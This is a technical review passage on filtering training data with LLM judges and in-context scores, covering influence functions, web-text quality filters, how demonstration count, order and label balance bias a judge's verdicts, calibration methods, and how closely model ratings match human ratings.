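Experiments show clear differences between giving a model information in its prompt and fine-tuning it on the same information. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) tested this with invented facts that no model could have seen in pretraining. Fine-tuned models sometimes generalised surprisingly narrowly, and models with the same facts in the prompt did better in some cases. An example could therefore look very useful in a prompt but teach the model much less in training.

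*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to many-shot filtering because it used up to 1,024 examples where a model's context window allowed. The researchers generated strings from artificial grammars and tested whether 18 models could distinguish correct strings from ones with a single error. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. After fine-tuning on enough strings (e.g. 512), every model scored above 0.99. With 32 strings in the prompt, results depended heavily on the model, and Llama-3.1-8B scored below 0.6. An in-context score from that model could easily make these strings look nearly worthless, although training on them works very well.

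They also measured whether the same test strings were easy or hard for a model after prompting and after fine-tuning. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. This is only indirect evidence about which training examples are best, because it measures which test items become easier. But it suggests that prompting resembles training less in the many-shot range.

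### Influence functions

To test an in-context score directly, a researcher needs another estimate of what training on each candidate would do. Influence functions provide one. They estimate how the loss on a test example $d$ would change if a training example $x$ counted slightly more in training:

$$I(d, x) = \nabla L(d)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(x)$$

Here $\nabla L(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$, which gives how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss and accounts for how the gradients change as the weights move. With this sign convention, a positive influence means that $x$ lowers the loss on $d$.

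For a model with a billion weights, $H$ has a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers often leave it out. What remains is the inner product of the two gradients, which approximates the effect of one training step:

$$L(d;\theta) - L(d;\theta - \eta\nabla L(x)) \approx \eta\,\nabla L(d)\cdot\nabla L(x)$$

Suppose a model has only two weights, the test example has gradient $(1, 2)$, and $\eta$ is 0.01. A candidate with gradient $(2, 1)$ has an inner product of 4, so a training step on it lowers the test loss by about 0.04. A candidate with gradient $(2, -1)$ has an inner product of 0 and barely changes the test loss. One with gradient $(-1, -1)$ raises the test loss by about 0.03.

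### Where the chain breaks

Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution*, used this to test the golden score from Nuggets, which counts how many test answers become easier to predict when one candidate is put in the prompt. They compared it with the number of test answers that improved after a single training step on the candidate, and with the inner product of the gradients.

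The test examples were 100 instructions from Alpaca. The candidates came from Alpaca, two sets of questions (one with accompanying documents and one without), and pretraining text. The table gives the rank correlation between each pair of scores, which is 1 if both scores put the candidates in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Each cell gives the result for Pythia-1b first, then Llama-3.2-3B.

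| Candidates | Prompt and gradient | Prompt and one training step | One training step and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.73 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.36 | 0.78 / 0.57 |
| Questions | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.78 / 0.87 |
| Questions with documents | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.17 / 0.26 | 0.86 / 0.88 |
| Pretraining text | 0.07 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.05 | 0.65 / 0.63 |

The last column stays fairly high throughout, so the gradient is a reasonable guide to a single training step whatever the candidate is. But the prompt and the training step agree only moderately when the candidates and the test are the same kind of task, and hardly at all when the tasks differ.

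Format may be part of the reason. One candidate example is a question about the age of the heroine of *Catching Fire*, with the answer "16-years-old". In a prompt, such a short answer could make the model more likely to give another short answer, which would raise its loss on a long response to an Alpaca instruction. A single training step on the same example probably affects the length of the model's answers much less.

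The prompt score agreed better with the gradient score when the candidate and test texts were more alike, but greater similarity made no difference when the candidates came from a different task than the test.

Even on Alpaca, the prompt score agreed better with the gradient score than with the one-step score for both models. If prompting resembles a training step, the opposite should hold, because the gradient only approximates that step. The one-step score may just be noisy, or the prompt and gradient scores may both respond to some general feature of the candidates, such as length.

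Jiao and colleagues also tested longer prompts, though only with a small transformer trained on linear regression. As they increased the number of demonstrations from 1 to 40, the agreement between prompt and gradient broke down. They suggest that examples can have effects together that they don't have separately. Nobody seems to have run the same test on a language model with hundreds of demonstrations.

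When a developer's candidate examples closely match the test, the prompt score still has the advantage that it needs less compute. Scoring all of Alpaca with Pythia-1b took 10 hours of GPU time, compared with 90 for the gradients.

### Training on the highest-scoring examples

Comparing prompt scores with gradient scores only checks one estimate against another, so Jiao and colleagues also trained on the selected data. They grouped the Alpaca examples by prompt score, drew 700 at random from each group, and fine-tuned Pythia-1b on them. They repeated this with groups of the same sizes formed from the gradient ranking. GPT-4 Turbo compared each fine-tuned model's responses to 805 instructions with those of the original Pythia-1b.

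| Prompt score of the group | Win rate, selected by prompt | Win rate, selected by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or below | 56.65% | 54.54% |
| Above 0.5 | 62.12% | 62.09% |
| Above 0.8 | 61.42% | 64.02% |
| Above 0.85 | 62.26% | 62.98% |
| Above 0.9 | 51.77% | 56.00% |

The score separates bad examples from decent ones. For the prompt score, raising the threshold above 0.5 did not help, and above 0.9 the win rate fell sharply. Training on the highest-scoring examples produced a worse model than training on the lowest-scoring ones.

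Some of these differences could be due to chance. With 805 instructions, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the 4.9-point gap between the top and bottom groups is borderline significant. The 10.5-point drop between the last two rows is too large for this error to explain, although another draw of 700 examples might well have given a different number.

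The size of the training set can't explain the drop, because every model trained on 700 examples. In the original Nuggets experiment, the top group also did worse than the one below it, but the top group was far smaller.

Loss of variety is more plausible. To score above 0.9, a candidate has to help with more than 90 of the 100 test instructions. An example that helps with nearly everything may mostly show the model what an Alpaca answer looks like, and 700 such examples would keep teaching it the same thing. Jiao and colleagues list the five best candidates for one test instruction, which asks for an array of the first ten prime numbers. The top candidate is that same instruction, since the test set came from Alpaca. The other four include requests for a random string of five letters and a random eight-character password.

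The gradient score's top group also did worse than the groups just below it, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to prompts. But the researchers didn't measure how varied each group was. A better test would be to remove near-repeats from the examples above 0.9, train on 700 of those that remain, and see whether the win rate recovers.

### The second copy of an example

All of these scores give each candidate a number of its own, as if the rest of the training set didn't matter. If $A(S)$ is the target model's accuracy after training on a set $S$, the value of adding $x$ is really

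$$V(x \mid S) = A(S \cup \{x\}) - A(S)$$

which depends on $S$. Duplicates are the simplest case. Suppose a pool contains a problem about a restaurant tip, an exact copy of it, and a problem about the area of a triangle. These are invented results on a test of 20 questions:

| Training set | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| Tip problem | 13 |
| Copy of the tip problem | 13 |
| Triangle problem | 11 |
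| Tip problem and its copy | 13 |
| Tip problem and triangle problem | 16 |

When each candidate is scored on its own, the tip problem and its copy each add five correct answers, and the triangle problem adds three. A filter that keeps the two highest-scoring candidates will therefore keep the tip problem and its copy. It will end up with 13 correct answers instead of 16, because the copy adds five when $S$ is empty but none once $S$ contains the original.

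Gradient scores have the same weakness. Inner products add up, so the predicted benefit of training on two copies of an example is twice that of one. But training on the first copy lowers the loss on that example, so the second usually has a smaller gradient and helps less.

Exact copies are easy to remove before scoring, but two differently worded problems that teach the same method are not. One remedy is to choose examples one after another, with the ones already chosen in the prompt, and to ask how much each remaining candidate adds:

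$$s(x \mid S) = L(D \mid S) - L(D \mid S, x)$$

This would be a natural use for a many-shot prompt, since $S$ soon grows to hundreds of examples. But choosing 700 examples from Alpaca this way, with 100 test questions, would take about 3.6 billion loss measurements, most of them with long prompts. Comparing whole selections, as Wen and Mou do, takes far less compute.

A score computed from a prompt may also be too low for a repeated example that would help in training. Ghosh and colleagues found that repeating the examples in a prompt made the models worse, because the copies used up space that new examples could have filled. Repetition helped in fine-tuning, where the Llama-2 models typically did best after seven or eight passes through the data, and the Llama-3 models after 37.

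### When filtering web text stops helping

The same question applies to judges' ratings. The best evidence on how quality filters affect training comes from two studies of pretraining. Their filters were rules and small classifiers, like the classifiers that developers train on a judge's ratings, and neither study used prompts.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* studied classifiers that score web pages by comparing them with a reference set. The researchers trained 350-million-parameter models on the highest-scoring pages and had enough data that they didn't need to repeat any page. As the filter became stricter, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose, but the loss on the reference set often fell at first and then rose again. For two of the reference sets, models trained on strictly filtered pages predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on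 unfiltered pages.

The explanation lies in what such a classifier computes. An ideal one gives page $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_{\text{web}}$ are the probabilities of the page in the reference set and on the web. Suppose page A has a probability of 0.02 in both, while page B has 0.01 in the reference set and 0.001 on the web. A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.91, although B is only half as typical of the reference set. The classifier rewards being unlike the web as much as being like the reference set.

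To confirm this, the researchers divided one reference set into ten parts by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the highest-scoring part and sharply raised it on the lowest-scoring part. The highest-scoring part was also the closest to the science questions, so accuracy on them rose while the average loss got worse.

This matters for in-context scores because many are designed to lower the loss on a trusted set. In the same study, a method meant to directly match the reference set achieved a lower loss on it. But when the reference set was OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with model-written answers, that method gave lower accuracy than the classifier. However, the classifier learned to treat short pages as better, because OpenOrca's texts are shorter than most web pages.

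Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether filtering helps at all if the developer has enough compute to keep training. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They trained models of various sizes for as long as they could and measured the average loss on three other text collections.

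For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five filtered versions, but for a 15-million-parameter model it showed no sign of overtaking four of them, even after 100 billion tokens of training. Whether the removed pages were useful or harmful therefore depended on model size and training length, which a quality score doesn't include.

Part of the result comes from running out of data. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so training for 10 billion tokens would mean going through them roughly 700 times, compared with 15 times for the full sample. A developer who can always find more good pages would not need to repeat them so often.

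Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the unfiltered 240-trillion-token archive would overtake training on a standard filtered version at around $10^{30}$ operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs. They extrapolate from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, which are at least 24,000 times smaller than the archive and contain far fewer duplicates. They expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is limited.

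Large models tolerated a lot of junk. Adding web pages with their words in random order eventually lowered the loss of a 330-million-parameter model, unless the scrambled pages outnumbered the original ones by eight to one. Mohri and colleagues don't expect the same tolerance for text that looks normal but is wrong, such as many pages giving Copenhagen as the capital of France. In a small check of Common Crawl on four academic subjects, pages that supported the correct answer to a question outnumbered pages that contradicted it by more than ten to one. Correct answers may not outnumber wrong ones in a fine-tuning set. If most of the set's answers to some type of question are wrong, longer training will only teach the model those answers more thoroughly.

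## How much do the verdicts depend on which demonstrations are shown?

With the same instructions and the same pool of candidates, a judge can select different training sets depending on the demonstrations in its prompt. Prompts can differ in the number of demonstrations, which ones are included, their order, and how many carry each label. With hundreds of demonstrations, choice and order usually matter much less than they do with a handful. Label balance can matter a great deal, but the evidence for this in judges comes from prompts with four demonstrations. None of the studies below trained a model on data that a judge had selected, and many tested classification or translation rather than judging.

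### Where the gains level off

*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2025) tested models of about 7 billion parameters with up to roughly 2,000 labelled demonstrations on five classification tasks, such as sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types. A version of Llama 2 adapted to read 80,000 tokens was on average 36.8 points more accurate with 1,000 demonstrations than with 10. Two much larger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, levelled off fairly early on a task with 151 labels. At least some of their gain came from learning which labels existed, since they produced fewer invalid labels as the prompt grew.

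A judge that answers Yes or No doesn't have to learn a long list of labels, so its gains from more demonstrations may end sooner than a many-label classifier's. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether a judge can stand in for human annotators, varied the number of examples from 0 to 15 on five datasets. Most results changed little after three to five examples, although two Gemini models kept improving up to 15 on one dataset. This range is too short to rule out later gains. Agarwal and colleagues' solution checker did better with 128 demonstrations than with a few, and Song and colleagues found that ratings kept getting steadier, though not necessarily more accurate. For scores computed from losses, however, three retrieved demonstrations did slightly better than ten.

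A longer prompt can also change the kind of mistakes a judge makes without changing how many it makes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent models decide whether answers to 600 very hard exam questions matched the correct answers. The shortest prompt had no examples, and the longest had detailed rules and more than four examples. Accuracy stayed close to its average of 96.5%, but the share of errors in which a judge accepted a wrong answer fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. If a judge made 350 errors on 10,000 candidates, that change would cut wrong acceptances from about 285 to 183 and raise wrong rejections from about 65 to 167.

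The improvement may not come from the examples, because the prompts with more examples also had longer instructions. The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. On answers where nearly all the judges agreed, some models' errors were all false accepts, while others' were all false rejects.

*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) tested two Gemini 1.5 models and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets. Performance generally began to fall once demonstrations filled more than a quarter of the context window. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has a window of 2 million tokens, that is about 1,250 demonstrations of 400 tokens each. But examples often had to be repeated to fill the window, so the effect of length can't be separated from the effect of repetition.

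### Random choice is usually good enough

When only a few demonstrations are shown, it helps to retrieve the ones most similar to the item in question. Bertsch and colleagues found that on the bank questions, retrieval beat random choice by 51.5 points with one demonstration, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500.

*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* compared choosing 64 demonstrations at random with four alternatives: the most similar examples, the most varied, the hardest, and a sequence from easy to hard. Only 18 of the 216 comparisons showed a statistically significant gain over random choice, and chance alone could produce up to about 11. A likely reason is that 64 examples already span most of the dataset. With each example represented as a point in space, sets of this size covered over 80% of the full dataset's volume on almost every task.

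A fixed random set of demonstrations is convenient for a filter because the developer can cache it. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers a compromise for prompts of 50 to 200 demonstrations. It puts a fixed random set first, then adds the 20 examples most similar to the item. Because the fixed set is cached, the model has to process only those 20 examples and the item each time. With two Gemini models, this method and a variant with a more diverse fixed set matched or beat the best alternative at as little as a tenth of the cost.

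Similar demonstrations may still help when the standard depends on the question. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes a study by McKechnie and colleagues in which a small Llama model judged whether documents were relevant to a search query. They recommended using many examples, all for the same query as the document being judged. In a filter for maths solutions, this would mean showing the model graded solutions to the same problem, which is rarely practical for a pool of a million different problems.

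### Order still matters if the labels are sorted

In tests by Bertsch and colleagues, shuffling the demonstrations changed less than half as many predictions when there were 1,000 demonstrations as when there were 10. But a random shuffle keeps the labels mixed. When the researchers instead grouped the demonstrations by label, accuracy on the 151-label task fell by 25.7 points with 1,169 demonstrations. A developer could accidentally do the same by pasting in a file of good examples followed by a file of bad ones.

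The order of demonstrations also matters when they contradict each other. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) describes an experiment in which models saw a run of examples with normal labels and an equally long run with reversed labels. The models' predictions leaned towards whichever run came last. If a developer tightens the grading standard and adds new examples at the end, the new examples will probably outweigh the old ones, but the old ones will still bias verdicts towards the looser standard.

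### Wrong labels hurt most on unfamiliar tasks

*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* replaced the outputs of some demonstrations with outputs from others to test the effect of errors. Performance held up fairly well while fewer than a quarter of the demonstrations were wrong, then fell. The drop was sharpest on hard tasks such as translation from English into Bemba or Ewe, probably because the models had little knowledge of these languages and had to rely on the prompt.

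The same problem probably affects filters. If the judge's standard already matches the developer's, a few wrong grades in the demonstrations needn't change its verdicts. If the developer's standard is unusual, the judge has to learn it from the demonstrations, so wrong grades do more damage.

Adding more demonstrations may not dilute the errors. Kossen and colleagues filled the whole context window, measured the probability of the correct label, and found that random labels did more damage as the number of examples grew. Earlier work had suggested that random labels barely hurt, but it used only 16 demonstrations and measured only accuracy. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *More is not always better?*, attribute part of the decline they see in many-shot prompts to accumulating noise, although their remedy is to fine-tune the model.

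The 18-dataset study also includes a many-shot filter. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 3,000 new examples for each task, then rated each one from 1 to 5 with 30 real examples in the prompt. The researchers averaged 30 ratings per example and kept the higher-rated half to use as extra demonstrations. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Translation | Reasoning | Classification |
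|---|---|---|---|
| Real examples only | 0.553 | 0.650 | 0.539 |
| Real and unfiltered synthetic | 0.552 | 0.666 | 0.548 |
| Real and filtered synthetic | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.560 |

The filter accounts for all of the gain on translation and more than half of it on classification. On reasoning, its effect is about as large as the variation between runs. The researchers used the kept examples only in a prompt. They didn't try the filter without the 30 real examples, so the benefit could come from the repeated ratings alone.

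### Three Yes labels out of four

*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) found that a model's answers are biased towards the label that appears most often in the prompt and towards labels that appear near the end. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested whether label frequency also affects a judge.

A video model answered questions about short clips, and LLaMA-3.1-8B, given only text, judged whether each answer matched the reference answer. The judge's prompt contained four demonstrations, each with a question, a reference answer, a generated answer and a verdict of Yes or No. The verdict on a new answer was whichever of those two words the judge gave the higher probability.

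The researchers used the same 200 answers from each of two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, under every prompt, so any change in the verdicts had to come from the judge. Two people also labelled every answer without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed on about 85% of the answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 decided the labels for the rest. The table gives the share of answers accepted.

| Demonstrations marked Yes | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
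|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 of 4, first set | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 of 4, second set | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

With three Yes labels, the judge accepted 29.5 and 19.5 points more than people did. Three No labels did not cause a comparable fall. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already favours Yes, so extra Yes labels strengthen that bias while extra No labels only cancel it. They didn't record the probabilities that would test this explanation, and the table fits it poorly, because with balanced labels the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three cases out of four.

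Each set had one question asking for a description, but the set with three Yes labels had one question about causes and two about timing, whereas the others had two about causes and one about timing. The researchers argue that this difference can't explain such a large jump, because average scores for the three categories differ by only about nine points. But those scores measure how well the system answered each category of question, not how demonstrations about timing affect the judge.

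Prompts with a single demonstration provide better support. Scores were 5.1 points higher with a Yes label than with a No label on NExT-QA, and 7.4 points higher on MSVD-QA. One of the Yes sets had the usual mix of questions and still beat both No sets. However, the video model also saw the demonstration in those runs, so its answers may have changed. The evidence for the large effect therefore comes from one set of four demonstrations and one small judge. The obvious next test would be a set with three Yes labels and the usual mix of questions.

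### What the same judge would do as a filter

Ahmad and colleagues were studying how to evaluate video models, but their counts for NExT-QA also show what the judge would have kept as a filter for training data. Here "good" means the human consensus accepted the answer.

| Demonstrations marked Yes | Answers kept | Good answers kept | Share of kept answers that are good | Good answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
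| No filter | 200 | 113 | 57% | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | 116 | 83 | 72% | 30 |
| 2 of 4, first set | 111 | 71 | 64% | 42 |
| 2 of 4, second set | 110 | 77 | 70% | 36 |
| 3 of 4 | 172 | 106 | 62% | 7 |

The judge with three Yes labels rejects hardly any good answers but keeps 66 bad ones, so its selection is only slightly purer than the unfiltered pool. With three No labels, it keeps 33 bad answers and rejects 30 good ones.

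Which filter is better depends on how much harm a bad example does. Suppose that each good example adds $v$ to the target model's performance and each bad one subtracts $c$. This ignores duplicates and other interactions between examples, but it makes the trade clear. The lenient filter is better when

$$106v - 66c > 83v - 33c$$

which means $c < 0.70v$. If a bad example does less than about 70% as much harm as a good example does good, the developer should accept the extra bad ones. If $c$ is below a third of $v$, it would be better still not to filter at all. A developer with plenty of candidates can afford to lose good ones and should usually prefer the stricter filter.

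The share of good examples in the pool matters too. If only 20% of the candidates were good and the judge's error rates stayed the same, good examples would make up about 33% of the strict filter's selection and 24% of the lenient one's, so neither filter would be much use for training data that has to be correct.

With the first balanced set, the model accepted 111 of the 200 answers, almost exactly as many as people did, but it misjudged 82, accepting 40 bad answers and rejecting 42 good ones. A sensible acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence of a good filter, because the two kinds of error can cancel out in the total. The second balanced set led to 13 fewer errors with the same label balance, so the advantage of the set with three No labels could also be due to its particular demonstrations.

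### Do models read the labels at all?

A second experiment seems to contradict this sensitivity to labels. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters to predict which of two responses a particular user would prefer. The prompt contained four of that user's earlier choices, each with one response labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The researchers then swapped the labels in some of these pairs, using only cases where the swap should have reversed the correct prediction. The models kept their original prediction 85.95% of the time.

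Telling the model to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help. It raised the share of changed predictions from 6.8% to 9.0% on one dataset and lowered it from 20.8% to 8.2% on another.

But these models had barely learned the task. On the dataset with the 6.8% figure, the smaller model was right 97% of the time on its training data but only 53% of the time on new data, where guessing would give 50%. It had probably memorised the training examples, and a model that doesn't use the labels wouldn't be expected to change its predictions when the labels change. A method that stores the user's choices in some of the model's weights before scoring raised the share of changed predictions to 77.8%. The larger reward model that Hong and colleagues trained to read demonstrations also followed reversed labels in most cases.

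Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, found the opposite extreme. Six base models (models without instruction tuning) with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters classified short descriptions as fitting a dog or a cat. When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", the models got at most 12% of the dog descriptions right, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 42% with seven "cat" labels to 0% with eight. When the labels were five different nonsense words, several models gave "dog" a probability below 0.2%, as though the labels in the prompt were the only possible answers.

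The two experiments changed different things, which makes their results easier to reconcile. Liu changed how often each label appeared. The other experiment swapped "chosen" and "rejected", which leaves one of each in every pair and changes only which response each label belongs to. A model can pick up label frequency by copying, but to use a swapped preference it has to infer what the preferred responses have in common.

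The form of the output probably also matters. In Liu's task, the model answers with one of the labels, so copying affects the answer directly. A reward model outputs a number, so it can't copy a label such as "chosen" as its answer. The judge that Ahmad and colleagues tested answers Yes or No, so it is closer to Liu's models.

The effect also depends on the model and the prompt format. It was much smaller when Liu used the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in its normal chat format, with an accuracy gap of 18 points. But the pattern reversed in another instruction-tuned model using its own chat format, so instruction tuning and a chat format don't reliably protect against the effect.

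Tests with flipped labels suggest that models only partly follow the labels in their demonstrations. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 79.3% accuracy over eight tasks with eight correctly labelled demonstrations and 52.8% with flipped ones. On the sentiment tasks, about half of its answers followed the flipped labels. The paper concludes that small models can't override the usual meanings of labels, and its main evidence is an "override rate" of exactly zero. But this rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so it is always zero.

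Kossen and colleagues found that older models given more examples learned flipped labels to some extent and then stopped improving. In the many-shot test by Agarwal and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro learned rotated labels more fully.

If a developer has only trusted examples of good data, every demonstration will have the verdict "keep", and the judge may approve nearly everything. In Liu's test, one correct example with the other label raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last, but made no difference when it came first. Doubling the number of demonstrations to 16 did not remove the effect in the one model Liu tried.

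### Balance, repetition and calibration

The simplest precaution is to include accepted and rejected examples in roughly equal numbers and in mixed order. The direct evidence for balance in a judge comes from the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues with four demonstrations, where balancing the labels corrected the acceptance rate but left many individual errors. It is still unclear whether the labels should be split evenly or match the proportions in the pool. Mixing the order has better support at scale, from the test with 1,169 demonstrations.

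Another precaution is to repeat the judging with several independent draws of demonstrations. In the video study, one draw of a single demonstration seemed to raise the NExT-QA score by 16.1 points over a prompt with no demonstrations. The average gain over five draws was 5.9 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. These scores also reflect changes in the video model's answers, so they overstate how much the judge alone varies.

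For a filter, the developer can take a majority vote. If three draws each misjudge a candidate with probability 0.3, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3(0.3)^2(0.7) + (0.3)^3 = 0.216$$

In practice the gain will be smaller, because the same model makes the errors and they will overlap. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) cites work in which voting over several demonstration orders beat calibration. Using different models should help more with errors that one model repeats. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff combined the ratings of three models, the average deviation from human ratings fell by 35% to 37%. Neither result shows what voting would add to a judge with hundreds of demonstrations, where order already matters less.

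Calibration corrects the label probabilities directly. The developer first measures how probable the judge finds each verdict when there is nothing to judge, for example by giving it "N/A" in place of a candidate. Call these probabilities $\bar P(\text{Yes})$ and $\bar P(\text{No})$. The corrected probability for candidate $x$ is

$$\tilde P(\text{Yes} \mid x) = \frac{P(\text{Yes} \mid x)/\bar P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes} \mid x)/\bar P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No} \mid x)/\bar P(\text{No})}$$

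If the judge gives Yes a probability of 0.8 for "N/A" and 0.7 for a real candidate, the candidate's corrected probability of Yes is 0.37, and the filter rejects it. A single "N/A" is a rather odd input, so *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) instead uses random words from the task's texts and averages over several samples.

The evidence for calibration is mixed. Liu tested it on a small model that had seen only one label. Calibration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% on arithmetic and from 0% to 60% on the animal task, but accuracy on a negation task stayed at 0%. Ahmad and colleagues recommend calibration for judges but didn't try it. Liu's prompts held at most 16 demonstrations, so it is unclear how well calibration works with hundreds.

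*Beyond Performance* (2024) proposes a version that may suit long prompts better. It removes one demonstration at a time, has the model predict that demonstration's label from the rest, and uses the average of these predictions as $\bar P$. With 8 and 16 demonstrations, this clearly beat the two methods based on meaningless text. With 128 demonstrations of 400 tokens each, it would take about 6.5 million tokens, but only once for a fixed prompt. If people supplied the labels, the same predictions would estimate how often the judge rejects good examples and accepts bad ones, before it filters anything.

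## How closely do models' quality ratings match people's?

Ahmad and colleagues tested a judge that, in one setting, accepted almost exactly as many answers as people did but misjudged 82 out of 200. Other common signs of a reliable judge can be misleading in similar ways.

A judge is consistent if it gives an example the same rating each time. It agrees with other judges, or with people, if they rate the same examples similarly. When an example can be checked against facts, a rating is correct if it fits them. Suppose a candidate example gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, and a judge rates it 9 out of 10 on each of a hundred runs. The judge is perfectly consistent but wrong, because the capital is Canberra. A second judge that learned from much the same web pages may also give it a 9, and so may a person rating in a hurry, so agreement doesn't guarantee that a rating is correct either.

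Most of the judges below were given written instructions and no demonstrations, and the main exception was given at most three demonstrations. None of the studies trained a target model on the examples a judge kept, so the results cover rated quality and correctness but not how useful the examples are for training.

### Agreement between judges and agreement with people

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of answers in eight Indian languages from 42 judges, of which 15 were existing models and 27 were modified versions of three of them. One of its two benchmarks contains health advice, and the other contains 1,182 answers about health, money and everyday life. The second is more informative because three people independently rated every answer, although only five of the judges rated it, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The table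 gives the average correlation between two raters.

| What they rated | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability (grammar and naturalness) | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations (unsupported content) | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
| Task quality (meeting checkable constraints) | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |

On linguistic acceptability, the model judges agreed with each other as much as people did, but a judge and a person agreed only 58% as well as two people did. Agreement among judges is therefore not enough to show that they can replace people. On task quality, where a rater can check the answer against the request, a judge and a person agreed 88% as well as two people did.

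Mukherjee and colleagues count hallucinations as a subjective rubric. This is a little odd, since a claim either has support or doesn't, but people agreed on hallucinations barely more than on grammar. Agreement seems to depend on how easily a rater can check the answer, though the study had only one easily checkable rubric.

A low correlation with people's ratings can reflect a difference in values more than a mistake by the judge. The researchers suggest that on health questions the judges favour medical completeness, while people also care about cost, access and reassurance. Asked about pets and allergies, for example, a model might stress special air filters where a family would rather start with washing their hands. This explanation is based on a few hand-picked examples.

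On the health benchmark, the 14 unmodified judges' ratings had an average correlation of only 0.093 with people's, and even GPT-5.5 reached only 0.123. These numbers are hard to interpret because the dataset merges 15 annotators' ratings into one set, so nobody can calculate how well the annotators agreed. If they agreed poorly, no judge could have done much better.

### Why more judges don't remove a shared error

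Averaging several judges is the usual remedy for an unreliable one. With $q(x)$ again the rating that candidate $x$ deserves, let $b(x)$ be the error that all the judges share and $\varepsilon_j(x)$ the error specific to judge $j$. The average of $m$ judges is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} G_j(x) = q(x) + b(x) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\varepsilon_j(x)$$

Only the last term shrinks as $m$ grows. If every judge overrates long answers by a point, so does the average of a hundred judges.

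The correlation between raters, $\rho$, determines how much averaging can help. A group of $m$ raters is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, and averaging them multiplies their correlation with an outside rating by $\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$, provided that their scores are equally spread out. However many raters there are, $n_{\text{eff}}$ never exceeds $1/\rho$. Applied to the correlations above, the formula gives these expected correlations with one further person:

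| Rubric | 1 judge | 5 judges | Unlimited judges | 1 person | Unlimited people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Hallucinations | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Task quality | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.69 |

Averaging helps, but on the first two rubrics even an unlimited number of judges would fall far short of a large panel of people. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of these judges would match even one person on those rubrics. They extrapolated from groups of one to five judges by assuming that each extra judge adds about 60% as much improvement as the previous one. Under the formula, the improvements shrink more slowly, and an unlimited group would roughly match one person. Their measured results for five judges are close to what the formula predicts, so I'd trust those results more than the extrapolation.

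Comparing a single judge with the average of three people can also make the judge look better than it is, because the average is less noisy than one person's ratings. On task quality, this raises the judge's correlation from 0.418 to 0.519. That is higher than the 0.474 between two people, but the 0.474 doesn't benefit from averaging. A fair comparison would hold out one person and measure both that person and the judge against the other two.

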